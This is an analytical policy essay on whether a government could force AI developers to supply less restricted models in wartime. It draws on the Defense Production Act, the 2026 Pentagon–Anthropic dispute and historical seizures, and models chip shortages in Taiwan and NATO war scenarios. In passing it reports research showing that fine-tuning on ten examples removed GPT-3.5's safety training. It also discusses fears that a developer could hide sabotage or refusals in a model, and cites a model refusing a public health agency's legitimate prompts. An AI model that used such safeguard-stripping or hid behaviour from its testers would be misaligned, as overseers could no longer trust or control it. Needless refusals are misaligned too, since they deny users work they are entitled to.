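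A developer's past sales could determine whether the law can force it to supply a less restricted model. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for national security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material. A company that has trained such a version can't easily claim that it doesn't supply less restricted models, though it could still argue that the Pentagon was asking for a much larger change.

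The government would probably have a better-than-even chance of getting an existing model on new terms, but a worse-than-even chance of forcing a company to retrain one under the Defense Production Act alone. In a war, the statute that covers products a company is "capable of" making would give the government a stronger argument for retraining, if the courts accepted that a model is a product.

### Would free speech protect a model's refusals?

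A developer could also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. American courts have treated computer code as expression since the 1990s. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites with a message she opposed. A company that has spent years deciding what its model should and shouldn't say could claim that forced retraining makes the company write something it objects to.

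Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI obtained an order for software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected that the government was making its engineers write code against their beliefs. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so the court never decided the free speech question. A judge in New York refused a comparable order that year, but because the statute didn't authorise it.

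The Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* is more helpful to the government. Law schools had objected to hosting military recruiters because the military banned openly gay soldiers. The Court ruled unanimously that Congress could require equal access, since hosting recruiters is conduct and nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for the schools' own. The output of a model that ranks targets on a secret network isn't a public statement by its developer either. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

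The argument seems strongest against an order to make a model express particular opinions. It is much weaker against an order to make one calculate a flight path, even though the developer's engineers might have to do similar work in both cases.

### Railways, radio and factories

The United States took over its railways in the last days of 1917 because the companies had failed to coordinate, though they had not refused to carry war supplies. Loaded freight cars were stuck for miles outside the eastern ports. A law Congress passed in August 1916 had given the president the power to take over transport in wartime. In March 1918 Congress promised the owners their average operating income from the three years before the takeover, and the Supreme Court later upheld federal control. William McAdoo, who ran the system, kept most of the managers and workers and raised wages. The government returned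 the lines in March 1920.

Radio is perhaps a closer comparison, because it was a young technology whose important patents had several owners. A 1912 law allowed the president to use or close stations in wartime, with compensation for the owners. The Navy took over the commercial stations in April 1917 and shut down amateur ones. It also promised manufacturers that it would deal with claims of patent infringement, so they could build sets with one another's inventions, which seizing the stations would not have made possible.

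During the Second World War the US government seized dozens of plants, mostly to end labour disputes. In June 1941, six months before the country entered the war, soldiers occupied a North American Aviation factory in California, although no law specifically authorised the seizure. Congress passed a law authorising such seizures in 1943. In 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office after he defied government orders in a union dispute.

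Most of these seizures are a poor guide to a conflict with an AI company. Striking workers often went back willingly once the government took charge, because it had backed at least some of their demands. At an AI company, the government might face opposition from both management and the employees it most needed.

The government can seize a company and still not get the production it needs. In April 1942 the Navy took over the aircraft maker Brewster because it was delivering too few planes, and installed new management. Brewster still produced far fewer fighters than the other companies building the same design, and the Navy cancelled its contract in 1944. Replacing the managers evidently wasn't enough to fix a badly run factory, and a research laboratory is harder to run.

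### Why *Youngstown* would not stop Congress

On 8 April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike he feared would cut off weapons for Korea. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the draft law and the requisition title of the Defense Production Act, which had not yet expired, both allowed the government to take property. His lawyers admitted that he had not met the conditions of either statute, and complained that one procedure was too slow. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. Truman relied instead on his own authority as president and commander-in-chief. Justice Hugo Black's majority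 opinion held that this wasn't enough, because taking private property to keep factories running is a matter for lawmakers.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has since had more influence than the majority opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when he acts with the approval of Congress, because he then has its powers as well as his own. His power is uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against what Congress has decided. Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category.

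His reasoning explains why the railway takeover survived in court and the steel seizure didn't, although the country was at war in both cases. *Youngstown* would be a serious obstacle if a president seized an AI company on his own authority because it refused to retrain a model. It would support him if Congress had passed a law allowing the seizure of AI companies in wartime, though the company could still demand payment, raise its free speech objection or argue that he had broken the law's conditions.

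The estimate therefore depends heavily on what Congress would do in a major war, which is hard to predict from how it acts in peacetime. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, objected to Hegseth's threat in February. Warren said Congress had not passed the Act to help him and Trump "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. But if China attacked American forces, many members might vote for powers they oppose today. A limited war that much of Congress dislikes, such as the one with Iran, is unlikely to have that effect.

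The speed of the *Youngstown* case should also reassure companies a little, since Truman held the mills for about eight weeks. A court could act as quickly for an AI company, but the government might be able to copy the weights in that time, and a judge who ordered the copies deleted would have trouble checking that they had been.

### China and France

China's National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since July 2010, combines powers that American law keeps apart or doesn't have. Once the national legislature's standing committee decides on mobilisation, the authorities may requisition civilian resources, including equipment and facilities. Owners must cooperate but are entitled to compensation for losses. Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 must perform defence service if called, with some exemptions. In an emergency, the government and the Central Military Commission can begin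 mobilising before the standing committee votes. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company could hardly expect a court to stop a requisition.

Beijing may seldom need the law to make its AI companies serve the military. According to the Cairo Review, China's policy is to steer companies before seizing them, and the state already does this through data rules, model registration, procurement and access to computing. The article also argues that a blunt takeover could drive away young engineers and destroy the incentives that made the companies good. It describes peacetime policy, though, and a government that believed it was losing a war might accept that damage.

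France changed its requisition law in August 2023, partly because of the war in Ukraine. The government can now authorise the requisition of people, companies, goods and services by a decree of the Council of Ministers. The threat that justifies it may be current or foreseeable, and may concern France's defence commitments to other countries, so France doesn't have to be at war. The state owes compensation for requisitions. An administrative judge can rule within 48 hours on an urgent claim that an order violates a basic freedom.

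The French law applies to staff as well as companies, so on paper it is broader than any US law, but it is largely untested on software. Mistral, the Paris company that builds Europe's best-known general-purpose models, supplies the French armed forces willingly.

### The need for willing staff

Removing a model's refusals takes much less skill than building the model. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, which cost less than 20 cents. A government that had a model's weights could probably make it more obedient without the people who trained it, though frontier models have changed since 2023 and an edited model might become unreliable in ways that matter on a battlefield.

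The government would need an AI company's staff to build the next model. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier company, imagines the government forcing Anthropic to hand over one model and then to retrain another. The seized model falls behind its competitors within three months, and the retrained one takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers then leave within a month, the company reorganises around the gaps, investors become nervous, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

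This thought experiment comes from someone who sympathises with the researchers, and it makes each step seem to lead inevitably to the next. Events in 2026 suggest that far fewer people would leave than have threatened to. Wartime patriotism might also persuade some to stay, and any who wanted to join another American company might find the government involved there too. But the central point about ageing models seems right. If a seized model stayed at the frontier for three months and the war lasted three years, the government would have an outdated model for 33 of the war's 36 months.

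Engineers who stay but hold back effort may be a larger problem than those who resign. A court can tell whether a steel mill has delivered a thousand tons of plate, but it can't easily tell whether a model performs badly because the engineers held back or because training went wrong, since the engineers themselves often don't know. Compulsion is therefore most useful for obtaining something that already exists, such as a finished model or a data centre, and least useful for research.

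### Control by degrees or outright takeover

Most writers on nationalising AI companies expect the government to gain control gradually while the companies stay privately owned. The Cairo Review predicts that the government will begin with reporting and testing, then set conditions on who may use a model, and then bring developers into classified work with priority access to chips and power. The government would take formal ownership only after those measures failed or a crisis struck.

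Recent events in the United States fit the early part of this sequence. An executive order in 2026 set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The government also temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model over a suspected way to bypass its safeguards. Trump has shown interest in government stakes in the leading companies, and the government already owns part of the chip maker Intel. This does not prove that further steps will follow, since governments have tested medicines and inspected banks for decades without taking over the companies.

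In a 2024 series of essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a more abrupt change. He argued that no private company could protect a superhuman AI from Chinese spies, and that a country wouldn't leave something so decisive for war to a company's chief executive. He expected a government project in 2027 or 2028, though he thought the companies might remain formally private and work with the state much as large arms contractors do. The disagreement is more about how suddenly the government would take charge than about who would own the companies.

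The railways illustrate a practical argument for takeover in wartime, which is that a government can pool resources. Suppose three developers each had a third of the available chips and were training similar models. A government that combined the chips could give one model three times the computing power, or train it in roughly a third of the time if the work divided perfectly. But it would also end the competition between developers that shows which methods work, and one bad decision could waste the whole country's effort. In a long regional war, contracts and priority orders would probably meet most military needs without that risk. In a great-power war, especially if chips from Taiwan stopped arriving, pooling might look much more attractive, and the government could do much of it through allocation under the Defense Production Act, without buying shares in the companies.

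A takeover might also last longer than the war. The Navy wanted to keep control of radio after 1918, but Congress refused and the commercial stations went back to their owners in 1920. The government could likewise return an AI company to its owners but keep a copy of its models.

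## What the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows about overriding a developer's limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best recent test of whether a government can override a frontier developer's usage restrictions. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic and moved to other suppliers, but never made it change its model or its contract. The courts have so far allowed the exclusion under one law but not under another. Much of the dispute happened before the Iran war began, so it is weaker evidence about wartime pressure than the dates might suggest.

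### The demand, the deadline and the designation

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a looser usage policy than ordinary customers had. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. This history, which the two sides largely accept, comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the Northern District of California.

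In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, traded drafts by email from December. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so Anthropic was now resisting a general policy.

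That month US forces captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro. In a conversation with one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as Maduro's capture, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative website RedState. Michael later cited the executive's question as a reason to distrust the company. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

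Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Judge Lin later noted that these threats contradicted each other because they treated the company as both dangerous and essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

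The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He posted the order at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then ordered the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The bombing of Iran began the following day.

The Pentagon made its formal case for the designation afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment on 2 March, and Hegseth signed determinations under two statutes on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The email, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, asked for one more change to a clause on bulk data collection, replacing "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". The new wording might have let the Pentagon do anything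 the law did not forbid. Anthropic received its notice of designation that day. It sued on 9 March in California and Washington, because the two statutes send challenges to different courts.

### The Pentagon's case

An armed force needs to know in advance what its tools will do. If a headquarters used Claude to sort warnings for its air defence crews and Claude declined a request, the crews would have no time to phone Anthropic or load another model, because a missile fired across the Gulf can arrive within minutes. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Judge Lin saw this as an offer to relax the limits and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to approve operations. Even on her interpretation, a commander would have had to wait for an answer.

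The Pentagon's case also rests on who is entitled to decide. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain him, but nobody elected Anthropic's board. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses once the military depends on its product. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda, and filed a brief on the government's side, but his distinction is reasonable.

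In 2025 Claude had also declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The episode shows that a trained refusal can surprise a customer who has a legitimate purpose. But it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built partly to avoid such refusals.

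### Anthropic's case

Anthropic wanted exceptions for two kinds of use, not a say over individual operations, and it gave a separate reason for each. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. For example, agencies can often buy personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of these records into profiles that no team of analysts would have time to compile. If Anthropic is right, a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it appears to.

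Good evidence supports the company's claim that the exceptions had hindered no mission. In the roughly two years they had applied, the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work, and the company's government customers praised Claude. But the Pentagon was worried partly about future operations. The ban on fully autonomous weapons did not hinder the military in 2025, but it might do so seriously in a war in which an enemy was jamming every link between weapons and their operators.

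Anthropic also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. That makes it hard to accept Hegseth's charge that the company wanted a veto over military operations, although switching during a war would have taken months.

Michael had warned in his assessment that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic answered that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model once it was on the Pentagon's systems. The government offered no evidence against this and argued instead that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a future version. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before use, which reduces that risk but does not remove it. If a model refused one in 10,000 requests of an important kind, testing 1,000 such requests would miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time.

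But every supplier's model has this weakness, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect. The Pentagon also accepted a deal that left OpenAI in control of its own classifiers. This suggests the Pentagon cared more about whether a company would accept its authority in the contract than about the chance that a model would refuse a request.

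### The courts' first decisions, made during the war

On 26 March Judge Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic, and one of the two designations until she could decide the case. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means.

On 8 April, however, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation. Its order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) relied expressly on the war. The three judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". They described the legal questions as novel and difficult and did not decide them.

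The judges also cited the disagreement over past operations, Anthropic's role in updating Claude, and the deference that courts owe the Pentagon on national security. Anthropic might therefore have lost in peacetime too, but the war probably made the decision easier. The judges' claim that a suspension would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier seems somewhat overstated, because the Pentagon could have ended its own contracts without any designation. However, it told Judge Lin that its ordinary powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor.

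The appeals court agreed to move quickly, but its final ruling came 170 days after this refusal. By then, on Michael's estimate, most of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models. A court's decision on interim relief may matter more to a wartime supplier than its final ruling on the law.

### "Adversary" in one law and "any person" in the other

Hegseth used two statutes that define a supply chain risk in similar but not identical words.

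| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do to a system or product | sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes, according to Judge Lin, and the appeals court did not disagree | No, according to the majority; yes, according to the dissent |
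| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August | Lost on 25 September, 2–1 |

Congress wrote § 3252 in 2010 because it feared that hostile suppliers could hide malicious code or counterfeit parts in military systems. Judge Lin concluded that the section covers covert acts by an adversary, so it does not apply to a supplier that openly argues about contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth did not tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence.

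Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit upheld Hegseth's use of it in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law covers this regardless of the company's motive. RedState quotes Katsas as writing that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

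The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also accepted the concern that a refusal during operations could lead to deaths, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

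Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's usage policy was purely a contract term, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The appeals court, however, found that Anthropic could enforce its contract through training. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic cannot change a model it has delivered but can train the next one to behave differently.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush, dissented. She wrote that Congress had aimed the law at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's view, contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

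The disagreement is at least as much about "manipulate" as about "any person". "Any person" removes the need to show that a supplier is an enemy, but it doesn't settle what the supplier must have done. In § 4713, "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and courts often interpret a general word in the light of the specific ones before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In the majority's favour, Congress chose wider words in 2018 than in 2010 and presumably intended the change to matter.

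Under the wider meaning, any firm that limits what its software does could be said to manipulate it. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic objects in its request for a rehearing that the law would now presumptively reach every government contractor. The secretary must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but those conditions offer little protection if judges defer heavily to his view.

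Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, either through the same panel or all its judges. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### Was it retaliation?

The Constitution bars the government from punishing a company for its opinions, even if the government could have dropped the company for another reason. Judge Lin thought the evidence of punishment was plain. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", Hegseth had accused it of arrogance, and Michael had counted its "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press as part of the risk in his assessment. Lin also found it hard to reconcile the email about a nearly finished deal with a real fear of sabotage.

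The appeals court concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy on AI safety. The court was reviewing a narrower measure than Judge Lin, whose case covered the president's order and Hegseth's ban on private business. This explains part of the difference between the rulings, but the judges also drew opposite conclusions from many of the same facts.

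If Anthropic had criticised the Pentagon but signed the contract, Hegseth would probably not have designated it, because he had given it until a deadline to avoid designation by signing. Judge Lin doubted this because government lawyers later said that the Pentagon feared hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. But the lawyers seem to have come up with this argument after the designation, so it is a poor guide to what Hegseth would have done in February.

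If Anthropic had refused quietly, the Pentagon would still have wanted another supplier, but it might have settled for ending the contract. The refusal therefore explains the search for a replacement fairly well, but it explains much less well why the administration also imposed a government-wide ban and told private contractors to stay away.

Hegseth's ban on private business with Anthropic was probably the most dangerous measure for the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell services to the Pentagon, and Anthropic needs large cloud companies to train and run its models. If all three had obeyed the ban, Anthropic could hardly have stayed at the frontier. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised the ban.

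The surviving designation is much milder. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work once a contracting officer has applied the exclusion to their contract, but they can generally use it elsewhere. Steptoe reported on 19 October that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly. Anthropic had told Judge Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. The $81.3 billion it raised in November suggests that investors were not very worried about the surviving designation.

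### Replacing Claude

On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by 1 September. The note on Mondaq gives the final deadline as 30 September, so the switch took a little longer than planned, but it was still quick by the Pentagon's standards. It helped that Palantir could swap the model behind Maven and that OpenAI and xAI were willing to supply one.

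The administration remained interested in Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model offered first for defensive cybersecurity, and discussed it with senior White House officials. Judge Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Two months before the announcement, Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. Those suppliers may have been able to replace Anthropic for summarising documents and sorting targets, but apparently not for finding flaws in software.

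The quick replacement of Claude in 2026 is therefore encouraging for a government with several equally good suppliers, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if the best model had no substitute.

### From one contract to general policy

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy of demanding "any lawful use" from AI developers. The main effect of Trump's national security memorandum NSPM-11, issued in June, was to extend that policy to the other national security agencies. A developer that objects can no longer expect better terms from an intelligence agency than from the Pentagon.

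NSPM-11 also provides for waivers, which presumably let an agency accept a developer's limits when it needs the model badly enough, as it might with a model like Mythos. Without waivers, a strict rule could deprive the government of the most capable system on the market. A developer with a clear technical lead might get a waiver, but a company whose rivals offer something similar probably wouldn't.

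What "lawful" means for weapons depends partly on the Pentagon's own rules. No US statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive of January 2023 requires such weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive most of that review when there is an urgent military need, and a major war would create many such needs.

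The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. It is unclear whether a revised version has taken effect. If a new directive dropped the review, a developer that had accepted an "any lawful use" clause would have no contractual grounds to object, unless its contract kept the earlier rules in force, as OpenAI says its own does. Anthropic's approach was to write the limit into the contract, so that a change in Pentagon policy would not affect it.

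### What the war changed

The Pentagon made its demand about five months before the Iran war, and Hegseth made it general policy seven weeks before the war. He threatened Anthropic four days before the first strikes and ordered the designation one day before them. Officials planning the strikes may have wanted to settle the dispute over their main model first, but Judge Lin's account of the facts doesn't link the deadline to the war. The questions about Claude's use in an operation also came up before the war, if that operation was the capture of Maduro.

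The war most clearly affected the appeals court's refusal in April to suspend the designation. Its effect on the September ruling is harder to find, because that ruling rests mainly on the wording of § 4713 and would apply just as well in peacetime. Hegseth had cited an urgent national security interest to skip the notice that § 4713 normally requires. The majority treated the lack of notice as a harmless error, so it did not have to rely on the war to excuse the omission.

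The war may also have made the Pentagon more cautious about cutting Claude off. US forces reportedly used the model to help choose targets in Iran during the first weeks of the bombing, just after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a risk to national security and ordered Claude's removal. If the Pentagon had really feared sabotage, it would have removed the model at once.

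## Working through two possible wars: Taiwan, and Russia against NATO

American officials think a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 is unlikely, and NATO officials say the same about a conventional Russian attack on the alliance in the coming year. Either war could still happen later. The two would affect AI very differently because most advanced chips come from Taiwan and almost none come from Europe.

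### How likely each war is

The United States considers a Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 because of delays in the Chinese armed forces and Beijing's hopes for Taiwan's 2028 election, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). China may consider force after the election if the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, wins again. Anti-corruption purges have also left China's highest military body with two working members out of seven, according to Centrum.cz's *Washington už nevěří na invazi na Tchaj-wan v roce 2027* (2026).

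Forecasting sites had moved the same way. Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022), which pools volunteers' predictions, put the chance of an invasion before 2028 at 20 per cent in July 2025, 15 per cent that October and 10 per cent in November. In July it also put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 30 per cent. A related Metaculus question put the chance of a full blockade before 2030 at 40 per cent, though only 90 people had answered it. In May 2026 Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 32 per cent, but its traders bet play money.

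Judging by these numbers, the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2030 seems to be about 20 per cent. If we assume the United States would join in three cases out of four, the chance of a US–China war over an invasion would be 15 per cent.

The estimates for Russia are vaguer. A NATO official quoted in LB.ua's *У НАТО не бачать змін на наступний рік щодо загрози нападу Росії* (2026) said that Russia's troops are tied down in Ukraine and would need several years to recover after a ceasefire. He did not rule out a limited attack, because the Kremlin has gone to war before with bad intelligence and too few soldiers. US intelligence agencies think President Putin could test NATO's resolve with a limited attack within the next few years, according to CP24's *U.S. intel assesses Putin could launch attack aimed at testing NATO unity* (2026). The Intellectualist's *U.S. Intelligence Sees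 Risk Putin Could Test NATO* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the risk runs from autumn 2026 to 2029 and that a ground attack remains improbable. In late August, European agencies saw no sign that Russia was planning an attack, according to The Straits Times' *No signs Russia prepping military attack on NATO countries, says EU official* (2026).

None of these officials gave a percentage, and most were describing a border incident or a small seizure of land, which would not necessarily lead to two years of fighting. Five per cent is a reasonable but rough guess for the chance of a war that long before 2030.

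Expert surveys are little help here. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Takeaways From CFR's 2026 Conflict Risk Assessment* (2025) reports that experts gave a crisis between China and Taiwan at least a 50 per cent chance in 2026. But a crisis is much less than a war, and the experts gave 28 of the survey's 30 scenarios at least that chance.

### Assumptions about money

Both scenarios start with an American defence budget of $1,000 billion, and both wars last two years. In the low case for Taiwan, the budget is 50 per cent higher by the second year. In the high case, it grows as it did in the Korean War, when the increase took three years. If the rise is steady, two-thirds of that increase, or $1,800 billion, would be complete by the second year.

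A war in Europe would probably raise American defence spending less than a war over Taiwan. The low case follows the post-2001 pattern, which adds about $130 billion by the second year, and the high case adds $500 billion. SIPRI put European NATO members' spending at $454 billion in 2024, and it has risen since, so $550 billion is a reasonable starting point. European spending rises by a quarter in the low case and doubles in the high case, much as Israel's did after 2023. Doubling would bring it to a little over 4 per cent of GDP, still below Poland's present share.

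AI gets 1 per cent of the increase in the low cases and 7 per cent in the high ones. All results are for the second year of war, because contracts and security approvals would delay most of the money in the first. The estimates leave out Japan, Australia and other Asian allies, which makes the Taiwan totals somewhat too low.

### Taiwan: how long could existing data centres keep training?

Taiwan makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Centrum.cz. That figure covers phone and computer chips as well as AI chips, and closely resembles one in a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry, which described factories in 2019. Taiwan's share of AI chips is probably still about as high, since the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the main processors that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design.

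Some advanced chipmaking capacity exists outside Taiwan. TSMC has made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, and a year later it produced the first wafer there for Nvidia's Blackwell processors. But an AI processor also has to be joined to stacks of fast memory, a step called advanced packaging, which TSMC was still doing in Taiwan. Amkor, an American packaging company, did not plan to start production in Arizona until 2028. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, but a designer would need a year or more to adapt a processor to their factories. Most of the fast memory comes from South Korea, which might not stay out of the war.

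China could stop Taiwan's chip production by blockading the island, without attacking a factory. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and has usually stored only about 11 days' supply of natural gas, while chip plants need uninterrupted power. Planes might still carry finished chips out, but there would soon be few left to export.

In the high case, Taiwanese supply stops for both years and the rest of the world delivers a tenth of the pre-war total. In the low case, a blockade stops Taiwanese supply for one year, and production then returns to its pre-war rate.

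Existing data centres would keep working. About three-quarters of the world's AI computing is in the United States, far from the fighting, and chips wear out slowly. Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model recorded about 220 faults in processors or their memory during 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia chips. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9 per cent of its chips in a year at that rate. The true loss is lower because technicians can restart or repair many of the faulty chips.

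Suppose the world's stock of AI chips would have doubled every year without a war. Annual deliveries before the war would equal the whole existing stock, so a tenth of those deliveries would almost exactly replace the 9 per cent of chips that failed. The stock would stay flat for two years instead of quadrupling. Developers could train models throughout the war, but by its end they would have about a quarter of the computing power they had expected, or just under half in the low case.

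Models would still improve if Taiwan's chip supply stopped. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months, which over two years is equivalent to three doublings of computing. Extra chips would have added two more, so a complete loss of Taiwanese supply would cut progress from five doublings to three. Three may be optimistic, because researchers need computing to discover better methods, and the estimate describes models from before 2024.

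### Why the power to allocate computing matters more than money

In the high case for Taiwan, military AI would receive an extra $126 billion in the second year, close to the Manhattan Project's share of the economy at its peak. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, puts the cost of an AI data centre at $50 billion or more per gigawatt. In peacetime, $126 billion would therefore buy up to about two and a half gigawatts.

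During the war, there would be few chips to buy. If civilian companies had $400 billion a year to spend on AI chips and the Pentagon added $100 billion, the Pentagon would have a fifth of the money and could expect about a fifth of the chips. With output at a tenth of normal, that would be about a fiftieth of a normal year's output, and the Pentagon's money would mostly raise the price for everyone.

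An order reserving a fifth of the computing that American companies already own would give the military ten times as much within weeks. With nine-tenths of the supply gone, the Defense Production Act's scarcity test would be easy to meet.

Allocation would also let the government press a developer over usage restrictions without ordering it to retrain anything. If a company refused an "any lawful use" clause, officials could assign its share of new chips to a rival and cite military need. The company could claim retaliation in court, as Anthropic did, but it would have to show that officials were punishing it rather than responding to a real shortage, which would be hard while chips were obviously scarce.

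The government would have reasons to limit how much computing it took from AI companies. Hospitals and power companies use the same data centres. A company that gave up a fifth of its computing would also lose some of the civilian customers whose money pays for its research, so a government that took too much early in the war might have weaker models by the end of it.

In the low case, the government would likely issue priority orders for computing and allocate new chips. In the high case, it would probably allocate existing computing as well. Congress seems less likely than not to pass a law letting the government take over a developer, because allocation would already give the government most of what it wanted and leave the companies' staff in place.

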